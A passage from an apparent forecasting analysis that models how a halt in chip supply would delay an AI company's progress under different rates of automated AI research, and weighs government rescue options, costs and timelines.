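| After automation, loop above 1 | 1.2 | 13% shorter | 6 | under 6 |

#### Before research is largely automated

Progress slows by far the most here if computing stops growing. It immediately drops from 14 points a year to 7, then keeps slowing because successive doublings take about 8, 10, 13, 18 and 24 months. What would have happened by mid-2028 happens in 2032 instead. The formula of Whitfill and colleagues implies an even greater slowdown, in which progress eventually dies away.

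But the 65-month figure applies only if chip deliveries stop the day investors lose confidence. If earlier orders keep the company's computing power growing for another year, it needs 25 months to gain the 21 points, a delay of seven months. If they keep it growing for two years, there is no delay. The 65-month figure is also sensitive to the core loop, which Cunningham and colleagues estimated only roughly.

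A government would have time for a rescue in this case, because it could act while the last orders were still arriving. Legislatures can move quickly in a financial crisis. In 2008, 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Congress authorised $700 billion to support the financial system. The US government could also afford to replace outside investors in AI. In the Morgan Stanley forecast, they supply roughly $360 billion a year, about 5% of the federal budget.

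Persuading a government to help would be the harder part. If AI couldn't yet do its own research, Congress might see it as one more industry that had borrowed too much. A government might also rescue the lenders without paying for any new data centres. Paying to finish half-built sites would help most, since new ones would produce nothing for a year or more.

#### After automation, with the core loop below 1

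The company now gets most of its progress from algorithms, so losing new chips delays it by only about three months over the first 21 points. The delay then grows, because each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The next 21 points take another 18 months, instead of the six they would have taken at the starting pace. Progress would be much faster than in 2026 for the first year and then slow down, even with AI doing all of the research.

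Cash reserves also matter more as time goes on. Gaining 42 points takes 27 months in all. By the earlier estimates, Anthropic's cash would run out sooner than that if it had no customers, whether it had to pay for its computing commitments over five years or ten. A company that still had sales could last longer.

If a rescue came a year into the stop, the company would be about 25 points ahead of where it started instead of 42. New data centres would again take too long to build, but a government could buy or rent existing chips from failed companies and give them to the strongest surviving one. It would have more reason to do so than before because it could see what automated research was producing. It might also fear that a foreign rival would buy the chips first. If the government demanded the right to approve each experiment in return, that requirement could weaken the core loop more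 than the extra chips helped it.

#### After the core loop exceeds 1

With a core loop of 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the company gains 21 points in under six months with no new chips. If its computing had kept roughly tripling each year and research had sped up in proportion, it would have made the same gain only about six weeks sooner. Any chips already on order would keep arriving during that time, and investors would probably still be reacting to the previous quarter's results.

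A slower start gives outsiders more time but doesn't change the direction. If full automation only doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the 21 points would take about 14 months. That could be long enough for a company with little cash to run out of money, but not for a new law like the SAFE AI Act to take effect.

The loop may not stay above 1 once the supply of chips stops growing, since many algorithms help mainly in larger training runs. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this effect is real but probably small, because companies likely measure their algorithmic progress every few months and training runs don't grow enough in that time to inflate the measurements much. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question, but they have not done so. If the effect is large, the loop falls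 back below 1, as in the previous case.

A rescue would be cheap because the government would only have to pay to keep the existing chips running. Using the earlier upper limit of $3.9 billion a month for Anthropic's costs, six months would cost about $23 billion, a third of one per cent of annual federal spending. A cloud company that was owed money might even keep the chips running without the government, in exchange for shares. The research would hardly go faster with a rescue than if the company had enough money of its own, but the government might end up owning the company in the months when its models improved most. If officials wanted to stop the research instead, they would have to use an executive order, because any budget or statute would come months too late.
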